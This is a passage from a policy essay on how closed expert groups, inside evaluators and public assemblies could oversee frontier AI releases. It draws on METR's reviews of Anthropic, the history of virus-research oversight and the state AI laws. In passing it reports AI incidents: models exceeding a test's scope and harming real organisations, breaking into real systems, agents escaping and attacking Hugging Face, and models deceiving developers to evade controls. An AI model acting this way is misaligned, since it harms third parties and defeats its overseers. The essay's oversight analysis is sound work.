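Removal was easier than the formal rules suggested. Jerome Ravetz, a historian of science and one of the four public-interest members, was active and often critical. After two years the ministry asked him in writing to stand down, citing "balance and continuity". Two of the other three wanted to leave anyway, so only one of the original four remained. Russell sees no reason why Ravetz couldn't have stayed. The ministry may have had a reason it didn't give, but whoever controls reappointment can remove critics without dismissing them.

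The group ended in 1984. The government said that experts now thought the hazards were smaller than they had feared, and that the work was moving into large industrial plants (Hansard, *Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group*). Margaret Thatcher had questioned the need for the group in 1980, but she was at first unconvinced when her education secretary proposed in December 1983 to close it, according to the file list in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Social services (Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG))* (2014). She agreed the next month. The file stayed confidential for thirty years.

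A committee under the Health and Safety Commission took over. *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms*, by the committee's secretary, Taylor, describes members representing employers and workers, alongside scientific and medical experts, and mentions no public-interest seats. ICI and the drug companies' association had earlier asked for such a change. It came after the fears had faded, so it doesn't prove that they captured the process, but the public-interest members, who had the least organised support, seem to have lost their place.

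### Jurors and cleared advocates

Courts have a longer record of showing secrets to people who don't work for the state. In American criminal trials, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 requires a defendant who wants to use classified material to give notice, and the judge holds a closed hearing on what the jury needs to see. The government can offer a substitute, such as a summary, but the judge should accept it only if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to make a defence. If the judge rejects the substitute and the Attorney General still refuses disclosure, the judge can dismiss the charges.

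Jurors do not need a security clearance to see classified evidence. Some judges let them read a full document while the witness refers to it only by codes, such as "the country in line three", so that the public gallery does not learn its contents. After the verdict, the judge can caution jurors not to reveal what they read. The defendant has to see what the jury sees. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that a trial judge was wrong to give jurors the full text of documents that the defendant had seen only in part.

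Attack code or a recipe for a pathogen would be too dangerous to show a jury, because one careless or dishonest juror could pass it on. The rule about refusal is easier to adopt. If a developer won't show its evidence to anyone outside the company, the closed group should decide as if that evidence didn't exist.

Britain uses security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, in some deportation and national security cases. A government law officer appoints the advocate, who reads the secret evidence, argues for the person it concerns and can challenge the claim that it must stay secret. Once the advocate has read the evidence, the two can't discuss the case without the court's permission, even to check whether the person was in a certain city on a certain day. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the government must reveal enough for the person to give the advocate useful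 instructions. Ian Macdonald, an early advocate, resigned in 2004 in protest at the detention of foreign suspects without trial, and was free to criticise the system in public but not to reveal the evidence.

An advocate for the public might work better in AI governance than in those courts, because a citizens' assembly can give its instructions before any testing, including the limits it wants and why. The advocate could then argue in the closed group for holding a model back, without having to look neutral. If something unforeseen came up, the advocate would need permission to ask the assembly a general question, and someone other than the developer should decide whether to allow it.

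### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies mostly admit outsiders by contract. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI within hours. Under Amodei's terms, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a team from an organisation such as METR would work inside the company, check that it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both training and finished models. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

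For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read drafts with and without Anthropic's redactions. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents they used internally, which became METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR also used non-public material to assess Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion.

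METR published its next review on 20 October, after the pledge but under older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend). They read only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made minor changes after the company commented.

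The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Because their conclusion relies mainly on the models' limited capability, it becomes weaker with each stronger model and can't serve as a standing approval.

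The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for each omission, since describing what the monitoring missed could help someone evade it. But the omissions made the company look better, and the public knows this only because outsiders had read both versions and could say so.

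A developer that can veto publication can distort the public record without editing any reviews. Suppose an evaluator writes ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and the developer blocks two of the critical ones. The public sees eight reviews, 75% of them favourable, although only 60% of the original ten were. Nobody can correct for this without knowing how many reviews the developer blocked.

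METR got better terms for its next review, of 5 November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic supplied a private version of its report and extensive other data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

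Even on these terms, evaluators depend on their host more than the other outsiders do.

| Form of access | Who appoints | What they may see | What they may say afterwards | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay members sworn to secrecy (Britain, 1976–84) | The ministry, after consulting unions and companies | Most proposals; sensitive ones only if they had signed and had no conflict | General reports to the bodies they came from; no details of sensitive proposals | The ministry, by not reappointing them |
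| Special advocates | A government law officer | The secret evidence in one case | Nothing about it to the person concerned without the court's permission | The state, by withdrawing clearance |
| Jurors | A draw from the public, then questioning in court | The documents the judge admits | The verdict; the judge may caution them about the rest | The judge |
| Evaluators under contract | Usually the developer | What the contract allows | What the contract allows | Usually the developer |

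### Choosing and paying the evaluators

Gyges argues that METR can't check Anthropic because it isn't independent, has too few staff and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR's published reviews weaken the claim that it isn't independent. It rejected the argument in the February report and in November raised the possibility that a threshold had been crossed, which an evaluator that mainly wanted to please the developer would be unlikely to do. Funding is also less of a problem for METR than for a commercial auditor. It relies on donations and, at least until 2025, took no fees from developers for its evaluations, though they gave it free use of their models.

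The point about authority is stronger. Anthropic has so far tolerated criticism that did not delay anything, and nobody knows what it would do if a review threatened a launch worth billions. The global assembly that Landemore and Tang want as a witness would have the same weakness if the companies could end its access.

A government evaluator avoids some of this, because the company can't dismiss its staff. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, reported that in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the test's scope and affected real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which appeared alongside an independent report, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as it usually did then. It has since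 stopped doing so. Because the harm happened during an outsider's test, evaluators need safety rules as well as rights.

Staffing may be the hardest of Gyges's three points to fix. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's models had broken into real systems. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three such cases. Preparing for an outside reader then improved the company's own check, because in August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

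Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, and its software flagged 9.2 million for further review by Claude. Reading each of those for one minute would take a person about 153,000 hours, or 77 working years. No outside team could do that, so evaluators will depend partly on the developer's own tools, including a model related to the ones they are judging. A random sample of a few thousand transcripts won't help much either, because it would almost never include any of four incidents among hundreds of millions. Evaluators could instead plant invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many the developer's search finds. If it found only twelve of twenty, the absence of real incidents in its results would not be reassuring.

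Developers could pay into a common fund, and a regulator would choose the evaluator and pay it from that fund. The contract should run for a fixed term, and a developer that wanted to end it early should have to give the regulator a reason. Legislators may soon get the chance to write such rules, since California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

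### Screening out critics

People who see attack code have to be vetted to make sure they won't sell it, but the process can exclude critics even if nobody involved dislikes them. Vetting officers tend to look at foreign ties, debts and past conduct, which could count against the many AI researchers who were born or have worked abroad. Requiring a confidentiality agreement also excludes anyone who refuses to sign, which in Britain kept the four union members out of sensitive cases.

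Access to confidential evidence doesn't always require vetting. American courts show jurors classified documents without vetting them. They can do this because a judge first removes whatever the jury doesn't need. An AI developer could do something similar by dividing its evidence into levels. Outsiders would only have to sign a promise of confidentiality to see the number of networks a model entered, the estimate of danger and the minutes of a disagreement. They would need full vetting to see attack code, pathogen recipes and details of how the model's weights are secured. If a vetting body rejects someone, it should have to explain why to an appeal panel that doesn't work for the developer.

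Ravetz's case also suggests that terms should be long enough for members to learn the subject, and that members should serve them in full. A body that wants "continuity" can stagger the terms so that a quarter of its members change each year, with no exceptions that would let anyone remove a particular member.

### When insiders start to agree with their hosts

In the 1970s Britain staffed a second advisory group, for dangerous pathogens, with experts whom laboratory workers would trust. In February 1976 one of its inspectors visited Henry Bedson's smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham, which had no airlock, shower or changing facilities. The inspector let this pass because Bedson had a reputation as a careful and experienced virologist, and they spent most of the visit talking about smallpox work in general. In August 1978 a university photographer fell ill with smallpox. She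 died that September, and Bedson killed himself the same month.

Inspectors from the World Health Organization criticised Bedson's safety procedures. Their weaker professional ties to him helped them see the problem, but the organisation let the work continue until a deadline it had already set. The official report on the outbreak was confidential, and its details first became public when a trade union published its copy. Later that year the government offered the unions a seat on the pathogens group.

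The same warning applies to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, did a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on why its supervisors had failed to restrain the banks before the financial crisis. He found that they deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to speak up to their superiors. Unlike METR, those supervisors worked for a public body with legal powers.

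METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accounting rules would disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit. Applying that rule to AI now might exclude many of the people who understand the models, because the field is small. Evaluators could at least declare such ties, and those with close ties to a developer could stay out of its reviews.

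Dividing the work can also create distance from the company. One team could work inside it, where people are more likely to mention a problem over lunch than to write it down. A second reader who has never met the staff could then check the same evidence against a list of basic requirements fixed beforehand. The Cambridge board reported that its members had never worried about the universities losing money or researchers, and a second reader from a hospital or a water utility would probably care as little about a company's launch date. If the team and the second reader disagreed, the closed group would have to hear both before it decided.

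## Reporting back to the public

Once the closed group has decided, the outsiders who read its evidence can say whether its account is fair, but the rest of the public still needs something to read. The group can publish a good deal without helping an attacker, because most of what people would want to check concerns how it behaved.

### What a closed group can publish

| Item | When to publish it | What readers can check | What may stay out |
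|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate and criteria | Before the first case | Whether the group changed the test to fit a result | Almost nothing |
| Members, their nominators and their income | On appointment | Whether one network dominates | A name that would put someone in danger |
| Conflicts of interest | With each decision | Whether a member with a stake took part | Private details |
| Number of cases | On fixed dates | Whether risky models bypass the group | Product names, before launch |
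| Votes | Totals at once, names later | Whether the group followed its voting rule | Who voted which way, for some years |
| Reasons | With each decision | Whether they match the criteria | Methods and targets |
| Log of withheld material | With each decision | How much is secret, on what ground and until when | The material itself |
| Full record | On a date set at the time of the decision | Whether the first account was fair | Whatever still needs secrecy |

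The number of cases reviewed can mislead the public, so the group should also publish how many models developers decided on their own didn't need review. A group that held back one of the three models it reviewed sounds strict, but less so if developers exempted thirty others.

Reasons can also be too vague to check. "We weighed the risks carefully and found them acceptable" would fit any approval. A useful reason includes the criterion, the estimate and the consideration that decided the case.

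The log has a precedent in American freedom-of-information lawsuits. Since 1973, courts have made agencies list the documents they withhold and give a legal ground for each. A closed group could also list who checked its reasons for secrecy and when the secrecy ends. The Federal Reserve's five-year delay would suit records of who said what, while the group can release other material once the reason for secrecy lapses.

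The timing of a notice can also reveal sensitive information. If a group normally publishes within a week and waits only when a flaw is unrepaired, attackers can infer from any delay that a flaw remains unrepaired. Publishing every notice on a fixed date each month removes that signal, but the public then hears about ordinary decisions a few weeks late.

### The bird flu papers

The nearest precedent for applying public rules in private is the US system for reviewing hazardous virus research, which grew out of a dispute over two papers. In 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin announced that they had each made strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Studies of H5N1 bird flu to require strict reviews*, the virus had been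 fatal in nearly 60% of cases, but people had mostly caught it directly from birds.

The journals Science and Nature were preparing to publish the work when the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal committee of outside experts, advised them to leave out the details that would let others repeat it. In December the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) asked the journals to censor some of the data (Medical Xpress, 2012). Flu researchers then voluntarily stopped such experiments, and a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing in full.

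In March the board read revised versions of both papers and changed its advice, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The government accepted the new advice on 20 April, while Dutch regulators were still debating, according to KFF Health News' *U.S. Gives Go-Ahead On Publication Of H5N1 Research* (2012).

Because the board's votes were public, anyone could see that it had reversed itself in about four months and that a third of its members still objected to one paper. But nobody had asked the board beforehand whether the scientists should do the experiments, and by the time it voted the experiments were finished, so it could rule only on publication.

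### A public rule, 2013 to 2017

In January 2013, 40 scientists announced the end of their voluntary halt, but only for countries with clear safety rules. The United States, the largest funder of flu research, did not yet have such rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume*. The US government introduced a special funding review for H5N1 studies the next month.

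Two accidents in 2014 made people worry about laboratories in general. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes them in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). In June, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they thought they had killed. In July, researchers found vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room at the Food and Drug Administration.

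That autumn the government paused funding for experiments that it expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to transmit. A long public review followed. According to PBS Wisconsin, it included two National Academies symposiums, a 1,000-page analysis of risks and benefits, and a separate ethical analysis. In 2016 the biosecurity board proposed extra oversight for a small class of experiments that could create a virus able to cause a pandemic. Specialists did most of the debating, but outsiders could follow the arguments.

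In 2017 HHS turned the results into a framework. Its agencies had to refer any proposal "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" to a departmental panel, which weighed the risks and benefits and made a recommendation that the funding agency could ignore. NIH lifted the pause that December. Fouchier was pleased but told reporters he had not seen details of the new review process (KPBS, 2017). The rule was public by then, but even a scientist it affected didn't know how the panel would apply it.

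### Two approvals that nobody announced

In 2018 the panel approved two H5N1 projects in the same two laboratories that had started the dispute, but the government did not announce the approvals. Science first reported them in February 2019, and KFF's *Controversial experiments that could make bird flu more risky poised to resume* repeats its account that the panel "quietly approved" the work. When The New York Times confirmed the story three weeks later, some scientists were outraged at how little they could learn about the decision, according to KFF's *U.S. Government Allows Controversial Research On Flu Viruses To Resume*.

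Critics in The Washington Post attacked the silence. HHS and NIH then publicised the two projects but kept the risk reviews private, according to UW–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*. Reporters still learned a good deal about the safeguards. In a New York Times article republished by Pulse Uganda, an official said that firefighters had orders never to enter the virus laboratory and to let it burn if it caught fire.

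The secrecy was hard to defend as a protection against misuse. Science and Nature had published the 2011 experiments in 2012, with the government's agreement. Six years later, the government did not disclose that it had approved more of this work, or why, though that information would not have taught anyone to make a virus.

GAO's 2023 audit asked whether the framework met five tests of effective oversight, including whether the overseer gives key information to the people most affected by the work. The framework fell short on that test and on the ability to carry out reviews. HHS had not defined "reasonably anticipated", so each agency could decide what to refer. The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* reports that the panel had considered only three proposals since 2017. Outsiders could not tell whether that was the right number or far too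 few without knowing how many similar proposals the agencies had not referred.

GAO recommended that HHS tell the public who sat on the panel, what expertise they had and how they applied the criteria. By December 2025 HHS still hadn't done so. A second GAO audit, *High Risk Research* (2026), found that HHS told other federal officials the number of high-risk projects, their risks and the safeguards, but didn't report this information more widely. Some HHS officials told the auditors they favoured publishing general information. The information already existed in a form that officials could share, so cost can't have been much of an obstacle.

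The public review therefore produced a definition, a set of criteria and a pause long enough to write them, but it didn't cover individual cases. People who had argued about the rule for three years learned from journalists how officials had used it.

### The 2026 rules for virus research

In May 2025 a White House order directed officials to tighten the rules on dangerous gain-of-function research, and NIH suspended funding for it the next month. The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July and bans federal funding for such research. The policy defines this as experiments that make a biological agent more harmful in any of seven listed ways and could seriously damage society. Research that might produce such an agent goes to a single independent review body.

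*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, promises a "public-facing" body that will restore trust. That body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish its recommendations every year. These requirements answer two of the complaints from 2019.

Under the policy, the public could still be unaware of another approval, since an annual report might not reveal it until many months after the work began. The body may leave out anything that might compromise national security, laboratory security, business secrets, personal information or intellectual property. It doesn't have to record what it left out or publish its votes or reasons. Its members are officials and experts, with no seats for the public, although the policy encourages universities to put local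 residents on their own review committees.

The new rules do better on referrals. Researchers must state in writing whether their work falls into a risky category, and the review body may randomly check up to 25% of the "no" answers each year. If 1,000 researchers say no and five of them are wrong, checking 250 would catch at least one of the five about 76% of the time. A researcher can lose up to five years of federal funding for a false statement, so this is a decent deterrent, but only if the body checks the full 25%.

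Vague wording may weaken all of this. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the policy will confuse people about which studies the government will support. An experiment "has the potential" to be dangerous if experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which is hardly clearer than "reasonably anticipated".

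The government gave its agencies until 18 October to set up the review body and until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance. The suspension of potentially dangerous projects lasts until both are in place. In August, NIH (2026) proposed that local biosafety committees post their membership online and use a required template for their minutes. Its consultation closed on 19 October.

### What AI developers publish and what they file

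Legislators have required AI developers to publish some documents and file others with an official. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, the Code of Practice sets out reporting duties for companies that have signed its safety chapter.

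| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer publishes | A safety framework; a transparency report with each new model | A safety framework; transparency reports | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce serious risks |
| Developer files | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger; summaries of the risks from internal use | Incidents within 72 hours; a disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Its full framework and model reports; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
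| Who receives the filings | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Registration open | Voluntary; the AI Act let the Commission start enforcing the underlying duties in August 2026 |

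Both state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their heaviest requirements, including the safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

New York's law used to be stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but said it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it closer to California's. They reduced the penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Legislators had already dropped a requirement for outside audits.

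MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* says the regulator may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", so it could require notices of individual decisions without new legislation. New York has also started preparing to enforce the law, with the attorney general announcing a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

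The public will see very little about incidents. New York exempts incident reports from its public records law (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). California does too, but from 2027 its emergency office must publish an annual summary without company names. Readers may still be able to guess the names because the law covers so few companies.

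The two states' definitions of a critical incident also leave out much of what happened this year. Both include losing control of a model if that kills or injures someone. California's also includes cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, apparently without hurting anyone, so their escape might not have counted unless they had also deceived OpenAI. The EU Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches and would probably have required a report within five days.

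### Federal attempts to override the states

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A president can't repeal a state law by order, so these challenges have to go through the courts.

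Developers want Congress to override the states, but it had passed no general law on private AI systems by 4 November 2026, according to 張 (2026), in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI asks Congress to put the common elements of the three state laws into federal law, add a stronger federal testing centre, and then bar states from regulating the same risks. A single standard would save companies work but make the federal definition of an incident the only one. OpenAI's blueprint refers to incidents "involving deployed models", which seems to leave out models still in training, such as the agent that reached a public chatbot in September.

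### How much developers should redact

The best argument for wider disclosure is that people can't debate a capability they don't know exists. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), by a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher who disagreed about an earlier Californian bill, proposes telling the public when a developer first sees a major new capability, but not how the developer achieved it. The developer's own safety plan would define which capabilities count as major, and a government institute could make the announcement without naming the company. Developers would also publish redacted versions of their arguments that their models are safe, for outside scientists to criticise.

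What a company publishes may be untrue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, recommends a "trust but verify" approach that includes outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harm after release. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

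OpenAI accepts public frameworks and transparency reports, and wants developers to disclose government testers' findings and their own responses. In return, it wants "appropriate redactions" for security, trade secrets and proprietary information. The security argument is sound for details such as the blind spots of monitoring software. Confidentiality can also make incident reports more candid, because lawyers will probably write them if staff expect a reporter to read them.

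Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses in confidence to a system run by NASA, which removes the names and publishes what happened. This protects the person who reports while letting everyone else learn from the mistake. The states' exemption from public records laws instead shields both the company and the contents of its report.

"Proprietary information" is a broader term for commercial secrecy, so redactions justified by it deserve the same suspicion. Redactions are also suspect when they all make the company look better, as the omissions METR found in one Anthropic report did.

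SB 53 has the most useful redaction rule so far. A developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years, which lets investigators compare the two versions later. But the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to read the redacted material at the time, and it sets no date for restoring it.

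A regulator could close both gaps by having an independent reader compare the two versions and publish one sentence on whether the missing material weakens the document's conclusion. The developer would set an end date for each redaction and have to justify any extension. The public would learn a lot from an unredacted sentence such as "we found two ways to disable the monitoring and have fixed one", which would be of little use to an attacker.

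### A model notice

In the invented water utilities case, suppose the public has chosen the 10% line and the closed group is the fifteen-member one, which needs ten votes to approve a release. The group could publish this notice.

| The notice | What readers can check |
|---|---|
| "Case 7. The developer asked to give its new model to twelve security firms." | Whether the group has reported every case, since a missing number would show |
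| "Our mandate, published before this case, tells us to refuse if the chance that a model could shut down an essential service unaided is above 10%. If our estimates fall on both sides of 10%, we must use the highest." | Whether the rule is the one the public set, and whether it came first |
| "The model entered 11 of 40 replica networks unaided. Its predecessor entered 2. An evaluator chosen by the regulator repeated the tests and got the same count." | Whether the evaluator, who is free to publish a correction, agrees |
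| "Our best estimate is 25%. Members' estimates ran from 8% to 30%, mainly because they disagreed about whether replicas are easier to attack than real networks." | Whether the rule leads to the decision; engineers elsewhere can debate the replicas |
| "We refused the request, by 9 votes to 5. One member withdrew because of a financial interest." | Whether the group followed its voting rule, and whether the declared interests explain the withdrawal |
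| "We will look at the request again at our next quarterly meeting. The developer has agreed to wait." | Whether the model turns up anywhere before then |
| "We withheld the attack methods until users have installed repairs; the firms' names until they receive access or the developer drops the plan; the contract values until release; and the record of who said what for five years. An independent reader agreed with these four and made us publish a fifth item, the predecessor's result." | How much is secret and why, and when to ask for it |

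The notice doesn't mention water or say that the repair will take ninety days. An attacker learns from it that some software has an unrepaired flaw, which is nearly always true, and that the group has seen an attack on it. The public can't confirm the count of eleven and has to rely on the evaluator, so the notice's reliability depends on the terms on which the evaluator works.

Published details that are harmless separately can reveal confidential information together. If only one member has declared shares in a security company, reporting that a member "withdrew because of a financial interest" may identify that company as one of the twelve firms whose names the group wanted to hide. The group could avoid this by making members sell any shares in security companies when they join.

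Other combinations will be harder to spot, so someone who hasn't seen the evidence should compare each draft with everything already public and try to guess what is missing. An AI model running on a secure computer could also do this cheaply. If either guesses that the missing detail is water, the group should rewrite the notice.

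## Putting the stages in order

The order of the stages affects what people know when they choose and how much anyone can still change. The notice on case 7 makes sense only because the public had chosen the 10% line before the developer asked to release its model. If an assembly had picked the line after the closed group met, the developer and the utilities would both have had reason to lobby its members.

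### Widening a discussion and settling it

Valkenburg and Cotella's *Governance of energy transitions* separates inclusion from closure, though people often treat opening up or closing down a discussion as one choice. Inclusion is the range of people who take part and the kinds of knowledge they bring. Closure is how far a matter has become fixed, so that people can no longer renegotiate it. Closure differs from secrecy, because a group can meet in private without fixing anything.

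A parliamentary debate involves few people and leaves much open to negotiation until it produces a law. A public debate includes far more people but can't issue a binding rule, so someone has to take its results to an institution that can. Other arrangements involve few people and leave little to negotiate. Valkenburg and Cotella call building these arrangements "infrastructuring", and include institutions and fixed habits as well as technology. They think such arrangements are very influential, though most people never notice them. A capability threshold in a company's safety policy is a good example.

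Who should be involved depends on what is uncertain. If people agree about values but not facts, experts can reduce the uncertainty. If they agree about facts but not values, they need a political debate. When both are in dispute, as they usually are with dangerous capabilities, people don't know which experts to consult until they know what matters, or what to debate until they know the facts.

The article is conceptual and doesn't put its kinds of governance in chronological order, but it suggests a working rule. An organiser should involve more people while it is still unclear what to ask, and settle any part of the answer only after the people who will live with it have had a chance to change it. Waiting too long to settle anything is also a problem, because the companies keep making decisions in the meantime.

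### Four possible orders

A transition arena begins with a closed group and later opens to outsiders. This order produces candour and a better-developed proposal, but the closed group may make the important choice before outsiders join, as happened when the Dutch energy platforms left out solar and wind. With dangerous capabilities, the closed group has also seen the test results, so it knows which limit would let the model through and will struggle to offer the public a neutral choice.

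If the public goes first, an assembly can set limits before anyone knows which company they will hurt, so its members can't tailor them to a particular case. A closed group then applies the limits to secret evidence. But the members have to choose the limits without seeing that evidence, and they may never hear how the group used them, as happened with the virus-research approvals of 2018. The limits may also be out of date by the time the group applies them.

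Running the two stages at once saves time. However, when the GM Nation? debate ran alongside field trials, the trial results came out after the meetings had ended. Parallel stages can help each other only if each shares its results by an agreed date, and an organiser with a tight deadline will be tempted to go ahead without whichever results are late.

Alternating rounds let people correct mistakes. The public sets a limit, the closed group applies it for a while, and the public reviews the results and adjusts the limit. This arrangement costs the most, members get tired, and whoever decides when a round ends can delay an awkward review. The European Union has tried a limited version. Missions Publiques' *When Citizens’ Recommendations Influence European Policies* (2026) reports that members of a 2024 panel on energy efficiency met again about two years later, on 6 February 2026, to hear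 what the European Commission had done with their 13 recommendations. As at the French convention's second meeting, members could judge the results but had no power over them.

For frontier AI, the best order seems to be public deliberation followed by closed decision-making, repeated every year. Repeating the process deals with the main weakness of deliberating in public first, provided that someone sets the date of the next round before the first case arrives.

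### Months against minutes

The latest European panel shows how long the open stage can take. Its first session ran from 18 to 20 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Citizens' Engagement Platform*. The Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* reports that about 150 people, chosen at random from all 27 member states, finished on 22 November with 23 recommendations. AI was one of their topics. The Commission calls this three months of work, but it took 65 days from first day to last.

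An official reply takes longer. An earlier panel, on fairness between generations, adopted its recommendations on 16 November 2025, and *Treating all generations fairly* (2026) describes the resulting Commission strategy on 5 March, up to 109 days later. The two figures total 174 days, nearly six months, not including recruitment.

| What happens | How long it takes |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff confirm or dismiss an alarm during training | Up to 60 minutes |
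| Anthropic shuts off two models after a government order (June 2026) | The same day |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models (September 2026) | 11 days |
| The government lifts its order on Anthropic | 18 days |
| A company decides on a release | A few weeks |
| A European citizens' panel meets, first day to last | 65 days |
| A panel meets and the Commission replies | Up to about 174 days |

Even a hurried assembly would be too slow. Members of European panels generate ideas in the first session, review them and draft recommendations in the second, and submit their conclusions in the third, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission completes long term EU budget with Citizens’ Panel recommendations*. Holding these sessions on three consecutive weekends would still take 17 days and leave members almost no time to read or change their minds in between. The government order of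 June 2026 arrived on a Friday, and an assembly that first met that evening would have finished only two days before the government lifted the order.

So the public has to give its instructions before the case exists, and those instructions go out of date quickly. The dangers that worried people changed between June and September 2026. In June the government feared that users would get round a model's safeguards. In July the worry was that agents would escape, and in September it was partly whether a model was honest about its own work. A mandate written in May that listed only misuse by people would have missed two of the three. Good briefing might have prevented that, since California's law already covered some kinds of loss of control.

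Some parts of a mandate become outdated faster than others. How much worse people think a disaster is than a delay probably changes slowly, but the list of dangers and the tests for them can change within months. The closed group should therefore be able to add a danger to the list at any time, but remove one only after public review. This makes the list longer and adds work, but that is a smaller problem than ignoring a new danger until the next review.

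### An emergency without a mandate

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government order barring all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two have the same underlying abilities, but Fable has more safeguards and was meant for general use. Because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, the company shut off both models for everyone.

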